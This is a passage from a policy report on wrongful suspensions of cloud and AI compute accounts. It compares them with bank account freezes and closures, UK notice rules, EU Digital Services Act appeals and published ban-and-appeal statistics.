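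Some customers, like Ayer, can't appeal without using the account the provider has locked. This problem is worst for customers who really have been hacked. In *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer accepts that Google should stop malicious traffic from a hijacked project, but asks for limited access so that the owner can cancel stolen keys and read the records of what happened. Without that access, the owner can't make the repairs that would justify lifting the suspension. The post gives only the customer's side, but the request is reasonable, and a provider could grant it without turning the chips back on.

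Customers who get their accounts back quickly have usually attracted attention or already know someone at the provider. Millions of people saw Dunnagan's complaint, an employee of Google DeepMind publicly promised to fix the problem, and Google restored the account within a day. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic briefly suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the popular AI agent OpenClaw, and reinstated him within hours of a public outcry. Railway had an account manager and got its account back within minutes of asking. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form.

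These reversals followed publicity, but that does not prove that publicity caused any of them. Publicity also does not always work. Google refused to return Mark's account even after his story appeared in one of the world's most prominent newspapers. If a provider is willing to admit a mistake, a viral post may bring the case to someone who can correct it, but a forty-person company that makes hospital software would probably not have that option.

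### What the providers are up against

All these cases became public because someone complained, usually someone who knew how to reach an audience, so they can't show how often providers make mistakes. Google Cloud may appear so often because it makes more errors than Amazon or Microsoft, because it has customers who write blogs, or by chance. Customers who did break the rules can also complain publicly, and the provider may not reply because it wants to protect the customer's privacy or its own detection methods.

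Correct suspensions attract much less sympathy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to pose as a dating agency and cheat young men in Indonesia. According to Insurance Journal (2026), OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and accounts whose owners posed as law firms and US officials.

Hill reported that in 2021 Google made more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled over 270,000 accounts as a result. Even if Google was right about 99.9% of those accounts, about 270 people were in Mark's position. Investigating every case thoroughly would take an enormous staff, but Google could investigate the much smaller number of cases in which the customer supplies a police report.

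Providers sometimes have to act within minutes. A thief who hijacks a cloud account can use its computers to mine cryptocurrency, a way of earning digital money, and keep the proceeds while the owner gets the bill. Railway suffered a real attack in October 2026, five months after Google wrongly suspended it. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) put the first break-in at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, and Railway's engineers noticed at 13:58. The attacker obtained private settings from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. A supplier that had spotted the intruder and frozen the affected systems that morning might have helped Railway.

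Google called the Dunnagan suspension "a mistake on our part". IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reported that Google said the error had nothing to do with his use of AI. Google compared its checks to a bank's monitoring for fraudulent access and said that they rarely produce false positives. It also promised to let more people recover their accounts by text message. That could help genuine owners whose accounts are flagged as belonging to bots or thieves, by giving them a quick way to prove who they are. It would not help the X-ray company, because nobody has questioned its identity.

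The argument for suspending first and asking later is also weaker when a provider is checking ownership, because a customer's shareholders usually don't change overnight, whereas a thief can do more damage every minute. Even the November rule allows data centres 90 days to obtain a licence for customers they already serve. A neocloud that thinks it has found a banned shareholder may have less time, especially if its chip supplier is threatening to cut it off, but it can usually take an hour to phone the customer before suspending it.

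## Wrongful freezes and account closures in banking

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking, where regulators can inspect a company's files, publish what they find and order compensation. No regulator appears to have done this to a cloud provider over a wrongful suspension, so banking has much better records of what goes wrong. However, those records are evidence about compute providers only by analogy.

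### From an alert to a closed account

Suppose a café owner in Ohio pays $9,500 in cash into her bank account four days in a row. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals sometimes avoid the report by splitting their money into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert when it detects this pattern. But the café may simply be busy, and its insurance may cover only $10,000 of cash on the premises.

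The software lists such alerts, and banks put a lot of effort into clearing backlogs, according to the accounting firm PwC (2019). An analyst looks at the café's history and usually closes the alert. If the deposits still look odd, the bank investigates further and may send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury. The law forbids the bank to tell the café owner about the report. The bank then decides separately whether to keep her as a customer. US law does not require a bank to close an account because it has filed a report, but banks often do so after several reports.

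The best figures for these stages come from a survey of 19 large American banks, the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4% of its reports. Combining the two gives a rough idea of the whole chain:

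10,000 alerts → 400 reports → 16 inquiries from law enforcement

The true ratio could be quite different. One report can cover several alerts, some reports start with a bank clerk rather than software, and a median across banks isn't the share of all reports. Investigators can also search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so a lack of contact doesn't prove that a report was useless, let alone that the customer was innocent. The institute is a lobby group for large banks, which would like to file fewer reports. FinCEN's account is much more favorable, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think-tank, accuses it of inflating its numbers.

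The surveyed banks also labelled about 2.36 million customers "high risk", but at the median bank only 6% of these customers were the subject of a report and 0.3% the subject of a law enforcement inquiry. These figures are probably the closest banking comparison to the high-risk profiles that Egan and Heim proposed, and they suggest that nearly all of a provider's customers who fit such a profile would be harmless.

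Screening for names on sanctions lists produced almost no true matches. The median rate was 0.00004%, and some banks found none among their customers. It isn't clear whether this is a share of everything the banks screened or only of the possible matches. If it is a share of everything screened, it mainly reflects how rare sanctioned people are rather than the quality of the software.

The volume has grown since. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 4.7 million suspicious activity reports for the 2024 fiscal year, or about 12,870 a day, from all kinds of financial institution. No comparable count exists of how many reports lead to closed accounts. Banks have a clear motive to close accounts, however. In another survey, banks told the Bank Policy Institute that each report took them 21.41 hours on average, against an official estimate of 1.98, according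 to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. A bank that expects to file three reports a year on the café could save more than 60 hours by closing the account, whether or not the owner has done anything wrong.

### Where "90 to 95% false positives" comes from

People who write about money laundering often say that 90 to 95% of bank alerts are false positives. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a fraud-detection software company's website, credits the figure to a PwC report but doesn't name it. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* says 95% and refers to the publication Global Investigations Review. Microsoft Azure, which sells computing services to banks, says 95 to 98% and gives no source. None of them describes a sample of alerts that anyone checked,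 so the figure is best treated as unverified.

It may still be about right. The 19 banks' numbers imply that around 96% of alerts did not lead to a report, if each report came from one alert. But that measures what the banks did with the alerts. Finding out how many flagged customers were innocent would require knowing how many of the unreported customers were laundering money and how many of the reported ones were not.

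The term "false positive rate" is also misleading. If 95% of alerts are wrong, the software's precision is 5%, but its false positive rate could still be well below 1%. Banks can tolerate a precision of 5% because an alert alone does nothing to the customer. The surveyed banks employed more than 14,000 people on money-laundering compliance, and their work included screening out most alerts. In each of the three American cases below, a company skipped this screening or got little protection from it.

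### TransUnion's terrorist alerts

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership to buy a car, and the dealer's credit check showed a possible match with a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. He was not on the list, but the dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car in her own name. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold an extra service that compared only people's first and last names with the list, without checking even their dates of birth, and marked any match on the credit report as a "potential match".

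Many people on the list have common names, so the service produced a large number of false positives. The X-ray company lost its chips in a similar way, except that its software matched the name of a fund. In 2010, a federal appeals court had already upheld a verdict against TransUnion over similar alerts, so the company had some warning.

Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone with such an alert on file during a seven-month period. The group had 8,185 members, and TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeal court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then overturned most of what was left, as the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some* (2021) reported. It held that only people who had suffered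 a concrete harm could sue in federal court. It compared the alerts on the other 6,332 people, which had apparently stayed in TransUnion's files, to an insulting letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer.

TransUnion settled the case for $9 million, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in December 2022 (*Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, 2022). The 1,853 qualified automatically, and the others could join if they showed that a business had seen their alert. Only 305 of the others filed claims, and the administrator accepted fewer than half. This left 1,939 people due a little over $2,200 each, more than eleven years after Ramirez's visit to the dealership. Their payments came to about $4.3 million, and the rest of the fund was for legal fees, costs and a separate award to Ramirez.

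Most of the people TransUnion flagged therefore got nothing, and many would never have known about the alert without the lawsuit. A compute provider's customer could be just as unaware of a flag in the provider's files until the provider acts on it or shares it with a competitor.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states through prepaid debit cards. Thieves copied or stole many of the cards, and cardholders reported the missing money to the bank. US law requires banks to investigate such reports, and at first Bank of America did, for example by checking ATM footage or comparing the place of withdrawal with where the cardholder lived.

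Reports jumped in the summer of 2020, and on 28 September the bank replaced the investigation with an automated filter. If a report met any of three indicators, the bank rejected the claim and froze the card. A cardholder who reported a $1,000 theft could lose the $1,000, the rest of her money and her future benefits, because the bank would not accept new payments into a frozen account.

The details are in *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A* (2022), a settlement order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Bank of America agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, the bank used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 claims from wrongly treated cardholders, and it knew or should have known that some of the decisions would be wrong. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying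 who was really committing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume.

The bank also applied the filter retroactively to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. The freezes did not work as planned for two months. When the bank noticed, it froze most of these claimants' accounts as well, on about 17 December 2020.

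To regain their accounts, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, not the bank. The department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020, and in August it was resolving 1% of calls. The bank had not told the department about the filter. It sent cardholders letters rejecting their claims without mentioning the freeze, and some of its agents wrongly said that the state had ordered it.

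Until March 2021, the bank made an exception only for people who complained of hardship through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press, and whose complaint reached its executives. Owners of suspended cloud accounts had a similar experience when their complaints spread online. Other cardholders waited weeks or months, and some lost their homes or cars. The bank then began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, and cardholders could lift the block by proving their identity directly to the bank. It kept using the filter to reject claims until June.

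Cardholders sued in January 2021. In July 2022, the CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022) fined it $125 million. The CFPB also banned the bank from freezing a benefit card solely because of an automated filter. The bank had to refund the rejected claims, pay each victim a lump sum for the time without money, and let those with larger losses apply to an independent administrator for more. The CFPB expected redress to total hundreds of millions of dollars, and it barred the bank from requiring anyone to give up the right to sue in return for payment.

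That right turned out to matter in August 2026, when a federal judge sent to trial most of the claims of more than 100,000 Californians against Bank of America, as the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* reported. Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), an announcement by lawyers for the cardholders, adds that the judge left a jury to decide whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression. According to Perera's *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (2026), the bank argues that new evidence of benefits fraud makes it impossible to try the claims together.

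The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, put benefits fraud during the pandemic at $100 billion to $135 billion nationwide. The bank had good reason to block suspicious cards quickly, but that doesn't explain why it made them so hard to unblock. The March 2021 change kept the automatic block and gave cardholders a quick way to get it lifted, which the bank could have offered from the start.

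### Wells Fargo's two-week freezes

From at least 2011 until October 2016, Wells Fargo used an automated system to look for fraudulent deposits, such as forged cheques. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts. A customer who deposited a suspect $300 cheque could also lose access to $4,000 in wages. The freeze lasted at least two weeks on average, after which the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

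More than a million Wells Fargo customers went without their money for at least two weeks and lost a bank account, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022). The bank changed the practice years before the order, and by the end of 2022 it was paying over $160 million to the people affected, or about $160 each.

In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter", but its order describes a system that picked out suspect accounts "for employee review", so the freezes were not purely automatic. Human involvement did not protect these customers, perhaps because the bank's standard response to suspected fraud was so drastic. The CFPB did not publish how many of the deposits were fraudulent, but its objection would hold even if most were, because Wells Fargo could have held the doubtful deposit and left the rest of the account alone.

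The order required this wherever a smaller hold was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. A cloud provider could similarly pause one suspicious job and let the customer's other work continue. That is harder than holding a cheque, since the provider may not know which job to pause. The order ended in January 2025, according to Wells Fargo (2025).

### Account closures and the people they affect

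British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in the 2021–22 financial year, up from some 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, released after a freedom of information request. In February 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from eight banks, which had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total. These figures don't show how many closures were wrongful. Some of the businesses had stopped trading, ignored requests for documents or broken the law. The committee was unhappy that some banks explained closures by citing their "risk appetite", which could cover almost any reason.

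Account closures became a political scandal in the summer of 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage. Internal documents showed that the bank had discussed his political views as well as his finances, and the chief executive of its parent company, NatWest, resigned. The FCA then reviewed account closures and published its findings in September 2023 and an update a year later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes. Banks and payment firms told the FCA that in the year to June 2023 they had not closed any account mainly because of the customer's politics. The FCA relied on the firms' own reports and said it needed to check further.

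The evidence of trouble is better for people whose religion, work or family connects them with countries that banks consider risky. In 2014 HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London, saying only that the mosque fell outside its risk appetite. The mosque later discovered that World-Check, a database that banks use for screening, listed it under terrorism because of its history before new trustees took over in 2005. The database's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages. An error in a shared database can affect a customer at several banks, and an error in a list that several compute providers bought from one screening company could likewise affect a customer at each of them.

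Surveys suggest that others have had trouble like the mosque's. In a 2017 survey of 305 American charities that work abroad, the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds had trouble with banks. Most of the trouble was delayed transfers and demands for more paperwork, and about 6% had lost an account. The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding reported in 2023 that 27% of American Muslims had faced problems with banking, compared with 12% of the general public. Both organisations campaign or do research on behalf of the groups concerned, and people who answer a survey usually can't know why a bank refused them. Still, name matching and country risk scores probably do produce a gap of this kind.

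One of two problems migrants face is de-risking. In 2013 Barclays decided to stop serving most of the small companies through which migrants send money home, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on. The High Court ordered Barclays to keep Dahabshiil's account open until a trial, because it was arguable that Barclays had abused a dominant market position. They settled the following year, and Dahabshiil got time to make other arrangements. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers who would draw closer scrutiny from regulators.

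The other problem comes from government lists. British law requires banks to refuse current accounts to people whom the Home Office lists as being in the country unlawfully. The Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration checked 169 people who had failed this test and found that 17 (10%) should not have been on the list. A precision of 90% is very high by the standards of financial crime alerts. But when the list is wrong, the bank has still applied the rule correctly and cannot know about the error, so complaining to the bank achieves little. A compute provider working from a government blacklist would be in the same position.

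### The American dispute over debanking

In the United States, the argument over account closures has mostly been about politics. Conservatives, gun companies and cryptocurrency firms have said for years that banks drop them because of their views or under quiet pressure from regulators. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which told regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. It also told them to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to punish those banks where the law allowed.

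In December 2025 the OCC published preliminary findings that all nine of the largest national banks had treated some lawful industries differently between 2020 and 2023, for example by refusing to serve them or requiring approval from senior staff. The industries included oil and gas, coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 the OCC and another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had proposed a rule to write the ban on reputation risk into their regulations. The Federal Reserve had already dropped the concept from its bank examinations.

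These findings concern policies on whole industries and don't show that banks often close personal accounts over politics. Reuters searched more than 8,000 complaints to the CFPB about closed accounts and found only 35 that used words such as "politics", "conservative" or "Christian". That search isn't conclusive, because customers whose banks give no reason may never suspect politics.

The changes do little for the café owner in Ohio. Her bank is worried about being fined for missing a money launderer, not about her politics, and that penalty remains in place. But the order did introduce a consequence for companies that turn away lawful customers, which export law still lacks. It applies only to some grounds for refusal, and a government can choose the grounds its supporters care about.

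### The British right to notice and reasons

Britain responded to its own scandal by requiring banks and payment companies to give customers at least 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) set out this rule, which took effect on 28 April 2026. The notice must explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and tell the customer how to complain to the bank and, if eligible, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with banks.

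Previously the minimum notice was two months, though some customers got less, and banks did not have to give reasons. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) says that two months was often too short to find another bank, and that customers had trouble challenging a decision without reasons. The government expects the change to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years.

The exceptions are wide:

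| Why the bank is closing the account | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Any reason not listed below | 90 days' notice, with reasons |
| Threatening or harassing the bank's staff, where the bank considers it an offence | Prompt notice with reasons, but no minimum period |
| False information at the start, without which the bank would have refused the customer | The same |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect a link with serious crime | No right to notice or reasons |
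| The bank cannot complete its identity and background checks | The same |
| The bank reasonably believes that the customer's dealings with others involve an offence and that the account was used for them | The same |
| Immigration law requires closure, or a regulator or minister orders it | The same |

If another law conflicts with the duty to give notice or reasons, the other law takes precedence. The first draft's test for serious crime would have required the bank to have a reasonable belief. Banks objected that they could rarely meet that test, and the Treasury lowered it to reasonable grounds to suspect.

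The customers who would gain most from an explanation may well not get one. If a bank wrongly suspects a British café owner of laundering money, it can close her account immediately and without explanation, provided it had reasonable grounds. A name match might be enough. A customer dropped for being unprofitable gets three months' notice and a written explanation. The difference has some logic, since a real launderer could use the three months to empty the account, but it means the rule protects customers more against de-risking than against false accusations.

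The rule also has gaps. Contracts made before 28 April 2026 keep the old two months' notice, so most existing customers have gained nothing yet. A bank and a business customer can agree to opt out unless the customer is a charity or a micro-enterprise (fewer than ten staff). The X-ray company has forty staff, so its bank could put the opt-out in its standard terms. The rule covers only the ending of contracts, so a bank that freezes an account without ending the contract, as Bank of America did, does not have to give 90 days' notice.

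### How well banking predicts compute enforcement

Banks and neoclouds both face large penalties for missing a violation and usually lose little by turning away an honest customer. Banks responded by filing millions of reports and dropping groups that were expensive to check. Compute providers will probably do some of the same, since they have thinner margins and less experience with compliance.

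Customers in both markets may also have no other provider to turn to. Barclays mattered so much to Dahabshiil because other large British banks had already withdrawn from the business. Few companies rent out compute on a large scale, and neoclouds that buy chips from the same sellers may have to accept the same conditions, so if one refuses a customer, the others could too.

But a bank that suspects something can send a report and leave the account open while investigators decide whether to act. The November export rule doesn't give data centres that option. Most flagged bank customers never notice anything, whereas under a duty to refuse, customers lose service even when the flag is doubtful. Egan and Heim's scheme is closer to banking in this respect, since it relies largely on reporting.

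The difference in customer numbers, however, makes the banking figures a poor guide to how accurate compute enforcement could be at the top of the market. Bank of America had hundreds of thousands of claims, and its excuse for not investigating them was that it couldn't. A provider with a few hundred large customers would not have that excuse. The figures are a better guide to what would happen if providers had to screen every small customer who signs up with a credit card.

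The harm from a wrongful freeze is also harder to undo in computing than in banking. Wells Fargo's customers suffered while they waited, but the bank eventually returned their money. A compute provider can refund prepaid credit and hand over stored files, but it can't restore two weeks of lost training time on 500 chips. A company whose product launch or funding depends on the model being trained could fail before it wins its appeal.

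On the other hand, few customers would be unable to pay their rent if they lost access to AI chips. The people whose benefits Bank of America froze were newly unemployed, and some were evicted. The X-ray company and its staff would probably survive a day offline. A short pause is therefore easier to justify for a compute provider than for a bank, as long as someone looks into the case during the pause. If the doubt is about who owns the customer and nobody is in immediate danger, the provider could go further and adopt the British rule, giving the company 90 days to produce its shareholder register or move its work elsewhere.

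## What an appeal must provide, and how well appeals work

Giving the X-ray company ninety days to produce a shareholder register would help only if its appeal reached someone who could restore its access to the chips. A support ticket often doesn't reach such a person. *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (2026), by the Google community manager ErikaB, explains that ordinary support teams cannot see how an appeal is progressing.

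An automatic recheck runs the same software again, which is enough when the facts have changed. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) usually reactivates an account within minutes once the customer pays an overdue bill by credit card, according to the help page *Reactivate suspended account*. But the X-ray company's shareholders haven't changed, so the software would match the same two names and reach the same result.

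A lawsuit can force a company to act, which a support ticket can't, but it is usually far too slow. The people in Sergio Ramirez's case against TransUnion waited more than eleven years for their money. A judge can sometimes issue an urgent order, as the High Court did when it told Barclays to keep Dahabshiil's account open, but a forty-person company may not be able to afford the lawyers.

### The parts of an appeal

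Customers have to know about a suspension before they can appeal it, and Google sent no notice of SSLMate's first suspension. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describe a partial solution. When Google disables someone's whole Google account, it emails a second address and sends a text message, if it has those details. A compute provider could ask every business customer for two contacts at sign-up, including one outside the account.

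The next requirement is a statement of reasons, a notice of what the provider decided, on what facts and under which rule. Told only that it breached the neocloud's terms, the X-ray company might send tax returns and a description of its software, which wouldn't help. If the neocloud writes that it matched the name of a 30% shareholder with a blacklisted firm's subsidiary, the company can send the fund's registration papers within the hour.

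A suspended customer may need records from its account to prove its case, and its files to carry on working elsewhere. *Urgent GCP project suspended for resource hijacking*, a post on Google's security forum, describes a customer who had access to neither the logs that would show which password a thief was using nor the controls to cancel it. Anthropic handles this better for its consumer accounts. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to download their data. A neocloud could likewise leave a suspended customer's storage readable.

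Interim relief means keeping or restoring some access during the appeal. Providing it can be surprisingly easy. In the earlier example, the neocloud wrongly believed that all 800 H100s in one building served Chinese-owned customers. The November rule's threshold is about 760, so taking 50 chips from the X-ray company would have brought the building below it even if that belief had been correct. The company could have gone on training with 450 chips instead of none. This would not satisfy a chip seller that forbids Chinese customers altogether.

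The reviewer should be a person who did not make the original decision, because someone who has closed an account has a reason to defend that decision. This could be difficult at a small neocloud, where one compliance officer might handle every case, but the firm could pay an outside lawyer for the few appeals it gets. The reviewer also needs to see more than the risk score that led to the suspension.

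If a provider has no deadline for answering an appeal, it can leave the appeal unanswered, and the customer then has no rejection to take to anyone else. British banking rules deal with this by setting a time limit. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures*, a bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint about a closure. After that, the customer can go to the ombudsman whether or not the bank has replied.

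An outside body matters because the provider's own reviewer works for a company that fears penalties for missing violators. But the outside body needs evidence to decide the case and a way to make the provider comply, and the European experience shows that it can lack both.

The last thing an appeal must provide is a remedy. Reopening the account may not be enough if the neocloud has rented the chips to someone else, reported the customer to the government or left the mistaken name match in its software. Google restored SSLMate's access and then suspended it twice more. The Financial Ombudsman Service can tell a bank to reopen an account, repay financial losses and compensate the customer for distress. For a compute customer, the equivalent would include new chip time and a correction to any report to the government.

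### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and web hosts, contains more of these parts than any other law now in force on this scale. Three of its articles are most relevant here.

Article 17 requires the provider to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts the provider relied on, whether it used automation, the legal or contractual rule involved, and how to challenge the decision. If the provider has the user's electronic contact details, it must send the statement no later than the day the restriction begins.

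Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. They can challenge the suspension of a service or an account as well as the removal of a post. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be fully automated. The article does not require a new reviewer or set a fixed number of days for an answer.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays the fees, and the user pays little or nothing. The body should decide within 90 days, or 180 if the dispute is highly complex. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the decision does not bind the platform. Either side can still go to court.

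Cloud customers get far fewer of these protections than Facebook users do. Article 17 of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*) applies to all hosting services, but Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms. A hosting service stores information at a customer's request, and cloud computing is one of the Act's examples. An online platform also spreads that information to the public. According to the Act's introduction, a cloud service is not a platform if spreading information is only a minor feature of it, or if it merely supplies the infrastructure for somebody else's website.

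| | Cloud hosting | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Yes, if the dispute is about the customer's information | Yes, with the same limit |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | No | Yes, except at micro and small firms |
| Out-of-court settlement (Article 21) | No | Yes, except at micro and small firms |

Article 17 requires a provider to give reasons only when it acts because information from the customer is illegal or breaks its terms. Suppose the X-ray company is in Denmark. Article 17 would apply if the neocloud suspended it for storing stolen hospital records. A suspension over the name of a shareholder would probably not be covered, because the objection is to who owns the company rather than to anything it stored. A suspension for running too large a training job is less clear, because the customer supplied the code and data but the neocloud would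 be objecting to how much computing the customer did with them.

The Digital Services Act can cover some of a company's services but not others. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) includes only the services that fall within the Act, which are certain features of the Claude.ai website.

During 2026, platforms, settlement bodies, national regulators and the European Commission have been working on best-practice recommendations for dispute settlement, partly to get platforms to hand over the evidence. Such recommendations could make Article 21 work better for social media users, but extending it to cloud hosting would require amending the Act.

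### How often appeals succeed in Europe

None of the published figures on appeals comes from a compute provider. The largest set is for European platforms. The European Commission reported in *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) that users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that the platforms had reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content. The Commission did not say what share of users appealed or how long they waited.

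The reversals mostly concern posts and other small items, which a platform can easily restore. Even so, 50 million is a lot of decisions for companies to reverse on review. We can infer little from an overturn rate about how often companies were wrong about people who never appealed, but it does show that companies were willing to change some decisions.

Settlement bodies overturn a larger share of decisions, though they see a much smaller and probably more determined group of users. The Commission put their overturn rate at 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025, for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified settlement body for those three platforms and a few others, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were within its remit, and it took 65 days on average to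 decide one. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the evidence.

The centre usually could not examine the disputed material because the platform didn't send it. In those cases the centre decides in the user's favour by default, and 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions were of this kind. Including these default decisions, users won 88% of their cases. But many of these wins had no practical value, because the decisions aren't binding and a platform that ignored the request for evidence can also ignore the result.

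Disputes over account suspensions, the closest comparison to a compute cut-off, had the worst results. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, the centre decided fewer than 150 on the evidence, and it sided with the user in 35% of those. In each dispute, the centre asks the platform for the last item that led to the suspension. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send the user's profile description instead, which the centre considers of little use. In one successful case, a Romanian TikTok user complained in March 2025 about a suspension for hate speech. In May the centre received the post and found no hate speech in it, and TikTok accepted the decision.

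The same problems appear at other settlement bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five of them. Eder and Russo work for one of the five, User Rights in Berlin, so they have an interest in the system's success. At User Rights, 66% of decisions about restricted content were based on missing information rather than a full review. The final outcome matched User Rights' view in almost 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases where User Rights had agreed with the platform from the start. Users who complained about Meta got what they wanted less than 7% of the time.

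More encouragingly, they found that 35.8% of completed cases were settled when User Rights sent the user's explanation to the platform and asked it to reconsider, before User Rights had to decide anything. The share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. A neocloud that seriously read the X-ray company's explanation could presumably settle the case at this stage, since comparing two registration numbers takes a few minutes.

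The Hungarian body turned away users whose accounts a platform had suspended after a hack, on the grounds that there was no separate decision to challenge. Appeals Centre Europe also excludes hacked accounts. If a compute appeals body copied that exclusion, it would shut out customers whose accounts hackers had used to train prohibited models.

A compute scheme could let its outside body demand evidence, but it would still need a rule for providers that don't send any. Letting the customer win automatically would be risky if the decision were binding, because someone who was building a weapon could get chips back due to a lost email. A daily fine for late evidence would put pressure on the provider without that danger.

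### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic is a closer comparison for compute providers than social networks are, and it publishes counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives the counts for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

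| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate because an appeal may concern a ban from an earlier period and some appeals may still have been open when Anthropic counted.

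Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of people who appealed hardly changed, but the success rate of appeals tripled. If it had stayed at 3.3%, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans in early 2026 instead of 42,000. Its software may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more generous, or the mix of accounts may have changed. Anthropic gives no explanation, and these totals alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

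It also doesn't publish how long appeals take. Its help page promises a reply as soon as possible and asks for patience, which is understandable given the volume. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take nearly 70 people six months of full-time work.

Anthropic also requires users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so they can use the form only if the ban doesn't block login.

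### The UK Financial Ombudsman

Few British bank customers who lose an account take the matter to the ombudsman. The House of Commons Treasury Committee (2024) published figures showing 3,858 complaints about account closures in the 2023–24 financial year, up 44% from the year before. The law firm Gherson, in *De-banking continues to rise in the UK*, gives 408,000 closures for about the same period. These figures suggest that just under 1% of closures led to a complaint to the ombudsman. Other customers will have complained only to their bank, and many may have had no reason to complain.

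The ombudsman upheld 36% of the closure complaints, compared with 27% or less in each of the three previous years. Businesses made 666 of the complaints, 81% more than the year before. Complaints about closures involving suspected financial crime or politically exposed people, such as senior officials, had almost tripled since 2020–21. The customers in these cases are the most similar to a company that a compute provider suspects of breaking an AI rule.

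The available figures on timing cover complaints of every kind. In its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service reported resolving 77% of cases within six months in 2025–26, excluding a large group about car finance. It resolved almost half of all cases within three months, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. If the bank used its full eight weeks and the ombudsman then took three months, the customer would wait almost five months.

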